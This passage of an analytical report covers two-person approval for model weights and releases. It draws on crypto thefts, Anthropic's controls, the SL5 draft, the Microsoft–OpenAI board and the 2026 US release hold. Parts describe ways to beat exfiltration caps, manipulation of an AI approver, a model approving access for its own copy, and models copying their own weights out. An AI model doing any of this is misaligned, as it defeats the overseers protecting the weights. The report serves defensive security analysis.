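The higher quorum makes theft harder but allows any two missing validators to stop every withdrawal. At a 5% failure rate for each validator, the chance of lockout rises from 0.003% to about 7%. The extra delay is normally negligible with automatic validators, but with human keyholders it lasts until the slowest of the eight responds, which could take days if one is travelling.

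Different organisations should also use different equipment. In October 2026 thieves took at least $86 million from more than 300 wallets that used devices from Ledger, a leading manufacturer. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that Ledger traced the devices to one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip that sent the owner's secret to the thieves. If keyholders at three separate companies had all bought from that reseller, their independence would not have protected them. Buying from several suppliers makes the initial setup take longer but adds no time to each approval.

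Checking a request on an independent display takes each signer perhaps a few minutes if someone has already prepared a readable description of it. The Bybit case suggests that signers need this check but skip it when a transfer looks routine. Software can do part of the checking. Blockaid argues that its automated co-signer could have protected Drift, but it sells the product and made the claim after the attack. Safe rebuilt its systems and changed its credentials after the Bybit theft. This removed the known fault, but a signer who relies only on Safe's page still depends on one supplier.

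A waiting period between approval and execution gives other people a chance to object. According to Blockaid, Drift's new council arrangement had no delay. A delay of one or two days would have exposed the takeover before it took effect, but only if somebody was watching and had the power to cancel it. Ronin's theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw money (Fortune, 2022), so a two-day delay would have passed without anyone objecting.

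The Neutron case shows the value of being able to stop a theft that has already begun. Neutron's operators paused the blockchain soon after the attack, and the operators of the connected Cosmos Hub then paused their own network for about 24 hours. The attacker got away with $1.8 million of the $9.5 million at risk. But the pause also stopped everyone else from using Cosmos Hub, and the operators moved tokens out of the attacker's wallet without the attacker's signature. Those tokens were stolen, but their recovery shows that operators who act together can override the ordinary rules of ownership.

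Starting and cancelling a release can require different numbers of keyholders. A developer could require five of seven keyholders and a two-day wait to publish weights, while allowing any one keyholder to cancel during the wait. A mistaken cancellation would delay publication by a few days, which matters much less than a mistaken publication. But the wait has to come before the keyholders decrypt anything. If enough of them collude, they can ignore the wait and combine their shares immediately, unless another party holds part of the key.

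Spending limits reduce how much a thief can take at once. Exchanges do this by keeping little money in hot wallets. Small withdrawals go through without delay, and larger ones wait until staff can reach the cold wallet. MEXC, itself an exchange, reports that the South Korean exchange Upbit decided after a theft to raise the share of customers' assets in cold storage from about 98% to 99%, well above the legal minimum of 80%. This practice would have limited the loss at Binance, where the thieves used hot wallets, but not at Bybit, which lost its money from a cold one. A limit also fails if the thief can change it. BlockSec found that Drift's attacker relaxed the protections on withdrawals after gaining the council's powers. Raising a limit should therefore require a larger quorum or a longer wait than spending within it.

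There is little evidence that these remedies prevent thefts. The cases show which protections were missing, and it is reasonable to think that working ones would have helped, but a company that stops an attack early may never publish the details. Neutron's pause is the clearest example of a remedy working, because the amount at risk and the amount lost are both known.

### Stolen money and stolen weights

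These attackers stole money, which left a gap in the owner's balance. Even the Ronin theft was discovered within a week. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so unusual network traffic may be the developer's only sign of the theft. A government that stole the weights for its own use would also have strong reason to keep it secret. The number of known thefts is therefore probably closer to the true number for cryptocurrency than for AI models.

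Stolen money can also be partly recovered. By early November, Binance and its partners had frozen or blocked about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the estimated loss, and the company later obtained a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Binance promised to cover customers' losses and said it had replaced 98% of the missing assets within two days. *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026) reports that customers still could not withdraw six currencies a week after the theft, and that Binance aimed to restart those withdrawals on 13 November. No company can freeze a copied set of model weights, and compensation does not take the weights away from whoever has them.

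Keyholders' motives also differ. A wallet's keyholders know that moving the money to themselves is theft. Keyholders at an AI developer could release a model because they believe everyone should have it, or approve a risky launch because they all own shares in the company. They could do either without a secret agreement or a bribe, so the scarcity of documented collusion among wallet keyholders is only weak reassurance about AI releases.

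## Two-person approval for access to model weights inside AI laboratories

Staff at an AI developer use the weights every day to train a model further, run it and study how it works, while a cryptocurrency exchange can leave most of its money in a cold wallet and rarely touch it. Requiring a key ceremony for each use of the weights would halt the developer's work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a lighter rule under which an employee needs one other person's approval to access the weights. A draft industry standard from March 2026 would add specially vetted approvers, guarded rooms and a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

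### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic introduced two-person approval for access to model weights in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee proves their identity with a physical security key, gives a reason for needing the weights, and waits for a second party to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Ronin lacked automatic expiry, so Axie DAO's old permission was still in force when an intruder found it.

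In October 2024, Anthropic made a similar, non-binding plan to end "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights", which its page of policy updates still displays (Anthropic, 2026). The plan also included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, so that fewer people would have a reason to request it.

Anthropic's two-party control appears to be dual authorization enforced by software, since Anthropic describes an approval system and does not mention a split key. Such a system is only as secure as the program that checks for approvals. To protect its security code, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change and extra reviews of some changes.

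Anthropic does not specify who can be the second party, which greatly affects how much protection the rule gives. Suppose an attacker has taken over one employee's account, and each colleague independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, careless or compromised. If any of 20 colleagues can approve the request, the chance that at least one of them would let the attacker through is 64%. If only four can approve, the chance is 19%. If the system picks one approver at random and does not let the requester try another, it is 5%.

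Almost everything known about the rule comes from Anthropic. The company reports that outside auditors examined an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it doesn't say what the improvements were.

### The SL5 draft standard

ASL-3 is not meant to stop the most capable governments. The usual scale for judging protection against them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to sophisticated states. These levels are separate from Anthropic's similarly named ones.

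Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest security level. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because they want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former one from Google DeepMind, contributed, though they may not endorse all of it and their companies may not follow it.

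The draft protects "covered models", which are those that a developer considers capable enough to need SL5. It places several barriers around them:

- **An isolated network.** The developer trains and runs covered models on a network with no outside connections.
- **Weight enclaves.** Inside that network, the weights stay in smaller enclaves, each in a single building. An enclave contains only the machines that need the weights directly. Every program must pass tests and carry a signature before it can run there.
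- **Guarded rooms.** The equipment is in rooms with interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting can enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- **Dual authorization.** The developer decides which actions need two approvals, with emphasis on operations that involve covered models or the keys protecting them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting.
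- **Technical enforcement.** Either each approver has only part of the necessary cryptographic secret, or a software workflow checks for the approvals.

Splitting a key between the approvers is a stronger form of enforcement than an approval workflow. An attacker who takes over the software can bypass the workflow, as DigiNotar's intruder did, but would still lack the split key. A split key is therefore better for rare operations such as copying the weights to a disk, but it is impractical for a server that has to load the weights after every restart.

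Thiergart and colleagues also want the weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, so that an intruder who controls the rest of the server can't read them. This would protect the weights of a model in daily use much better. Current chips fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection.

The vetting is a private version of a government security clearance. Candidates for the highest level fill in a long disclosure form, and interviewers question them and their references. The developer screens them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting has limits and leave open whether companies will need help from a government. A company that can check only lawfully available records could easily miss an employee placed by a foreign state, as some cryptocurrency companies did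 with North Korean workers.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Two-person approval does not protect model weights if both approvers are corrupt or an attacker bypasses the approval system. The remaining defence is to limit how fast data can leave the protected machines. Because the weights are very large files, copying them out would then take a long time.

In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as preliminary. It combines them with monitoring so that security systems can block unusual traffic. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a fixed cap, which would slow even an undetected thief.

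They leave the size of the cap to each developer, so the figures here are only an illustration. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes). At a cap of 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second, copying the file takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The table shows other rates. Its last column is based on four bytes per token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step.

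| Outbound rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if compressed to a quarter | Tokens of text per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a fast network with no cap) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 312 million |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours | 2.5 million |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 250,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days | 25,000 |

A cap of 1 megabyte a second would let 5,000 AI agents each write 50 tokens a second. This could be enough for a model that a developer uses only for its own research, but not for one that serves millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

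The third column matters because a thief may not need a perfect copy. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes the model somewhat less accurate but reduces the file to a quarter of its size. A thief could also take a different part of the file from each of several enclaves. If four enclaves each had their own cap of 1 megabyte a second, a thief could take a compressed copy in about 35 hours instead of 23 days. A developer should therefore set one cap on the combined output of all the enclaves.

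A cap on outgoing data gives little protection to small secrets. A decryption key is typically 32 bytes long, so a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights could send the key out almost instantly. A description of a serious software flaw might take a few thousand bytes. Controlling high-stakes outputs therefore requires people or software to review the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

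The draft requires anything too large for the cap to be moved on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that this could make training one model across several sites impractical. The rule also gives a dishonest employee a legitimate reason to carry a complete copy of the weights out of the building, so a second approver could be most useful for these transfers.

### Who counts as an insider

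When ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic's policy was to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The policy excluded governments that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten private groups with similar resources.

In a footnote, Anthropic distinguished "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access. It promised strong controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated ones from the standard. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3.

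By that definition, the standard excludes every employee who can file a request under two-party control. The rule may still stop one of them from acting alone, but Anthropic claimed only that it makes an attacker who takes over a single account less likely to reach the weights. The cryptocurrency thefts suggest that account takeovers are a more common danger than employees acting alone.

A public dispute over the definition began in November 2025, after Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models, as Amazon and Google already did. A critic argued that a senior executive at any of the three hosting companies could order a team to open the machines and extract the weights. Since corporate espionage teams were on Anthropic's list, the critic concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. The critic thought such a theft was unlikely but believed Anthropic had promised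 to withstand it.

A senior security official at Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but another employee replied that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. When questioned further, the second employee said they understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, the standard still required protection against cloud workers who could reach the machines without such authorisation. The employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against these workers, but did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

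The footnote's wording is broader than that explanation, because it refers to access to systems that process the weights rather than access to the weights themselves. The critic estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access, but could not explain why Anthropic had chosen that wording.

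There was also a technical disagreement about what cloud staff could do. Amazon designs its servers so that none of its employees can log in and read a customer's data, and the security company NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this. But someone who can open a server may not need to log in. Thiergart and colleagues give the critic some support in the SL5 draft, where they point out that the commercial threat models for AI chips exclude physical attacks. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, but outsiders can't inspect them. The public evidence shows that the policy was unclear, but not that its protections were inadequate.

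Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promises to maintain or improve the company's ASL-3 protections. It also recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers should be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

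### Delays, fatigue and emergencies

The delay caused by a two-person rule depends mainly on how often employees need direct access to the weights. Those who only send questions to a model don't need it, but those who study its internal workings often do. Anthropic's report gives no figures for how many requests employees make, how long they wait or how often a colleague refuses.

Suppose a laboratory handles 100 requests a day. If each takes an approver three minutes, approvers spend five hours a day on them. If each requester waits 20 minutes, they wait about 33 hours in total, although they can do other work in the meantime. This is a noticeable burden, but a small one for a company with thousands of employees.

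The SL5 draft would reduce the number of requests by having people approve programs. Once a program has passed its tests and been signed, it can run in the enclave without a new decision each time. Certificate authorities do something similar when they approve an intermediate key and let software use it. But researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside the enclave, so someone who normally changes an experiment every few minutes would have to wait for testing and a signature after each change.

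Fatigue may be a bigger problem than delay. An approver who has seen thousands of legitimate requests has little reason to read the next one carefully, and Bybit's signers failed to check a transfer carefully because it looked routine. If approvers properly examine only one request in five, a false request has an 80% chance of getting through.

Permissions that expire quickly can help by forcing a thief to seek approval repeatedly. If each request has an 80% chance of approval and copying the weights takes ten, the chance that all ten are approved is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A cap on outbound data makes this defense more likely to work, because the thief has to keep access for days. But short permissions also create more legitimate requests, which tires approvers. The 11% figure assumes that each check is independent, whereas a colleague who trusted the requester the first time will probably do so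 again. Rotating the approvers, as NIST suggests for dual authorization, would reduce both this problem and the risk of collusion.

If a system fails at night and no second approver answers, the engineer on duty may need a way around the two-person rule. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk where public safety depends on a quick response. A common solution is an emergency account that one person can use alone. Using it sets off an alarm and leads to a review. Such an account is also an obvious target for attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, but did not explain what the exceptions were.

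Most emergencies don't require anyone to copy the weights. An engineer may need to shut down a server, cut off a customer or restart a service from an approved copy. A developer could let one person do these things at any hour and still require two people to export or decrypt a copy, even in an emergency.

Anthropic has been studying how much productivity it would lose under much stricter isolation. In May 2026, it doubted whether isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years (*Previous goals*, 2026). In the latest update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments, was running work in them to measure the loss, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It published no measurements, and it had given less attention to the project's physical security work in favour of other work. The update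 does not mention two-party control.

### Whether an AI agent can approve a request

An AI agent could examine every request in full, at any hour, without tiring as people do. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Letting an AI agent act as the second party for access to weights would be a small extension of this practice.

The SL5 draft would make it hard for an AI agent to serve as a custodian. The NIST rule it builds on requires two authorised individuals, and an AI agent could not go through the interviews and background checks for the role. Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned or compromised AI models as a kind of insider threat, because a model might try to sabotage research or copy its own weights outside the laboratory. They leave specific measures against this to later versions of the draft.

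An attacker could word the reason for a request to manipulate the AI agent, and the draft warns about similar attacks on AI systems that review code. If the same model checks every request, a trick that works once may work every time, so more copies of the agent would not be independent approvers. If AI agents also submit requests, a model could approve access for another copy of itself.

It is safer to use an AI agent as an additional check that can refuse a request or send it for closer review, but never counts towards the two approvals. An attacker who fooled the agent would still have to get past two people. The main drawback would be false alarms, which a person could overrule.

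### Access by staff and release to the public

Two-party control governs employees' access to the weights, while a separate process governs public release. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final deployment decision after reviewing a risk report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

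Approving access to the weights is separate from deciding to release the model. An engineer may have approval to load the weights for a test long before anyone has decided to launch the model. Two engineers who approve each other's requests could leak a model that the executives had decided to withhold, and the executives could launch a dangerous model without anyone breaking the access rules. Both approvers normally work for the same company, so its management could pressure both of them. Designs that split keys between organisations try to avoid this weakness.

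People can also misuse a model without access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A two-person rule for access to the weights would not have limited what those contractors could ask.

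## The joint Microsoft–OpenAI board for approving releases

Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. It reportedly failed both when Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's clearance and when OpenAI's directors heard that the board had approved features it had not.

### What the board reviewed

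Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement on its safety policies for the British government's AI summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. The board had to review any model that crossed a threshold before its first release or its "downstream deployment", such as use in a product. Staff gave the board detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviewed each finished product, where it could add further safeguards and measure their effect.

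Microsoft's description of the board omits who sat on it, what the thresholds were and how many members had to agree. If each company had a veto, the board was a 2-of-2 quorum. If members voted individually, the company with more seats could have won every vote. Both companies also stood to gain from a launch, so they could have approved a risky one without colluding.

With thresholds, the board does not have to review every small update, but somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed one. Whoever decides can keep a model from reaching the board without any member's agreement.

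### The test in India

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings about India. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 there through its search engine, Bing. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board.

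The model Microsoft tested was most likely GPT-4 running inside Bing, rather than OpenAI's own chatbot. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the test had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had. A passage from the investigation that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* refers instead to "an early version of ChatGPT", but Microsoft's own statements are better evidence.

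Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, learned of the test by chance when an employee asked her, as she left a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, so it is unclear when Altman found out. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

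A test on real users of a search engine looks like a downstream deployment under Microsoft's 2023 description, though the companies may have worded the rule differently in 2022. Microsoft also said in that description that the board had reviewed GPT-4. This does not contradict the reports from India, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 publicly until March 2023 and the board could have reviewed it after the test.

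Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's advice on another occasion too. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on unreleased GPT-4 to Bing. This was not necessarily a second breach of the board's rules, because a warning does not amount to a refusal.

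### Three approvals or one

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the joint board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book. TBPN Digest (2025), a weaker source, adds that Toner discovered this by asking for the documentation.

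Toner and McCauley were among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned. Toner said in 2024 that the four who voted for the dismissal "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley similarly said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, in a video deposition that a jury saw in May 2026. The deposition was part of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early backer of the company who now runs a rival. These statements support the directors' general complaint about Altman's candour, but they are not independent evidence of what the joint board had approved.

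In the same trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a later model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to TechYes. AI Directory, an unsigned news digest, reports that she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

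Musk's lawyer described what appears to be the same event differently, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that, assuming the allegation was true, directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If both accounts concern GPT-4 Turbo, they disagree about whether a review took place, which a dated record could have settled.

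### What a lock could have prevented

The joint board's approval rule was a promise, and Microsoft could evidently run GPT-4 in Bing without the board's agreement. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers and supplied them to Microsoft for use in products.

Suppose that GPT-4's weights had been encrypted instead, with each company holding one of two shares of the key. Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's help to load the model for the first time. But it had a legitimate need to do so long before the launch, to build and test the new version of Bing. Once OpenAI had agreed to that, Microsoft could also have used the decrypted copy on its servers to answer questions from users in India. The split key would not have controlled how Microsoft used the model after loading it, which was what the dispute was about.

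A program that required a signed approval for each new use could have stopped a team at Microsoft from starting the test in haste or through a misunderstanding. Microsoft's administrators could still have removed the check from their own servers, but they would have had to do so deliberately.

OpenAI would have had more control if it had run the model itself and let Microsoft send questions to it, because it could then have limited the number of questions to suit the purpose it had approved. If 200 engineers each sent 50 questions a day, they would send 10,000 in total. A public test in which 100,000 users each asked one question a day would add another 100,000. A cap of 20,000 a day would be twice what the engineers needed, but the public test would use it up in four to five hours. A test on a few thousand people could still stay under the cap. The cap would also have to run on machines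 that Microsoft could not alter, which was a problem because OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data centres. Some newer designs try to hide a model's weights even from the owner of the machine.

A promise can be enough if breaking it has serious consequences and the other side finds out. OpenAI had some leverage because Microsoft wanted its future models, but OpenAI's directors could not use it over a test they had not heard about. Without any cryptography, the companies could have required Microsoft to report every test on the public to OpenAI's directors. A company determined to hide a test could ignore that duty, but a formal report would have been more dependable than an employee's remark after a meeting.

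### A signed record of approvals

A signed record would have helped most with the disputed enhancements. For each decision, the joint board could have written a short, dated statement that identified the model, described the feature and its intended users, and set any conditions. The members who agreed would have signed it. Toner could have checked Altman's three claims against these statements and found that only one had a record.

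A missing entry is good evidence that the board did not approve a release only if everyone has agreed beforehand that an approval doesn't count until it is listed. Otherwise, someone can say that the board approved it and the paperwork is late. Exemptions need entries too. A lawyer who decides that a model does not need a review should sign a statement giving the reason. With such a statement, Murati could have read the legal department's decision instead of relying on Altman's account of it.

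Publishing the full statements could reveal unreleased features to competitors. The board could instead give the text to the directors and publish only its fingerprint, calculated from the text and a long random number so that outsiders could not guess the contents. Anyone who later received the text and the number could confirm that nobody had changed the statement since the board published the fingerprint.

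The record alone would not have stopped the Indian test. A browser can reject a certificate that is missing from the public logs, but Bing users could not tell which model was answering or whether anyone had approved it. However, an OpenAI employee who knew about the test could have checked the record and shown the directors that no approval covered the test.

Signatures also show little about the quality of a review. According to live notes from the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Unlike the DNS keyholders, members of a safety board must judge incomplete evidence, so they should record their decision, the tests they relied on and any dissent.

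Adding such a record would cost little time. Preparing the evidence for a review is the slow part, and the signatures would take minutes.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI now

The joint board's current status is unclear. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that it expected the process to evolve. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, November 2025), an article about who can halt OpenAI's releases, does not mention the joint board, but that doesn't mean the companies have dissolved it.

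OpenAI also has its own chain of approval. Under its 2023 safety plan, an advisory group reviews safety reports, executives make the decisions, and the directors can reverse them, as Tong reported for Reuters. A Safety and Security Committee is now central to that oversight. Altman left the committee in September 2024, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

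O'Brien reports that the committee has four members and can halt a release it finds unsafe. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and the other three members also sit on OpenAI's board. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new corporate structure. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls the company. He is not on the company's own board but may observe its meetings.

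This committee has a veto, so a launch goes ahead unless enough members act in time to stop it. O'Brien does not give the committee's voting rule, but if a veto takes a majority, three of the four members must agree. Suppose each member independently has a 20% chance of being out of reach or poorly informed when a dangerous launch is due. There is then an 18% chance that fewer than three can act, in which case the launch proceeds. If OpenAI instead needed three members' signatures to launch, the same absences would delay it. There is no public sign that a fixed number of people must sign before OpenAI can release a model.

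The committee's power may also be weaker in practice than the word "halt" suggests. Kolter said it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group often critical of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be very important or could be "just the words on paper".

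All four members also depend on the company for information, much as Bybit's signers depended on one web page. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that OpenAI's earlier directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The agreement with California gives Kolter access to the information that the company's board receives about safety decisions, but that helps only if the executives tell the board what it needs to know. OpenAI could reduce this dependence by letting the committee question the safety testers directly and by setting its servers to refuse a new model without the committee's signature.

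In June 2026, Altman opposed a legal requirement for outside approval before release and urged Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). The US government nevertheless held back some model releases that summer.

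## The US government's hold on model releases in summer 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own. Neither company had given the government a share of a key or a seat on a safety board. Ten days before the first intervention, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary.

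### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. They had to develop classified tests of models' cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

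Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let officials examine it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Officials can examine the model for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does, so a staged release could take much longer than 30 days. An earlier draft gave officials 90 days for the review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked that draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, PBS reported.

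The order's section on reviews states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence to release a model. But the order also leaves each department's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's two models were versions of the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme that had begun in April with an earlier Mythos model.

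| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw both, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for named organisations; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
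| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| About 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the first days. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The administration tried for hours on Friday, 12 June, to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model before turning to compulsion.

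The letter required a licence for the use of either model by any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic did not object in principle to a government veto, but wanted the law to set a fair and transparent process for it.

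David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to repair the safeguards or to withdraw the model (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had obtained one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic chose those tests and had a strong interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response went far beyond what the report supported.

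At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. He said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. Commerce could therefore require a licence on its own, although four departments would normally have a say in granting it. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said Commerce had evaluated the risks.

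The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

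The Commerce Department's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's.

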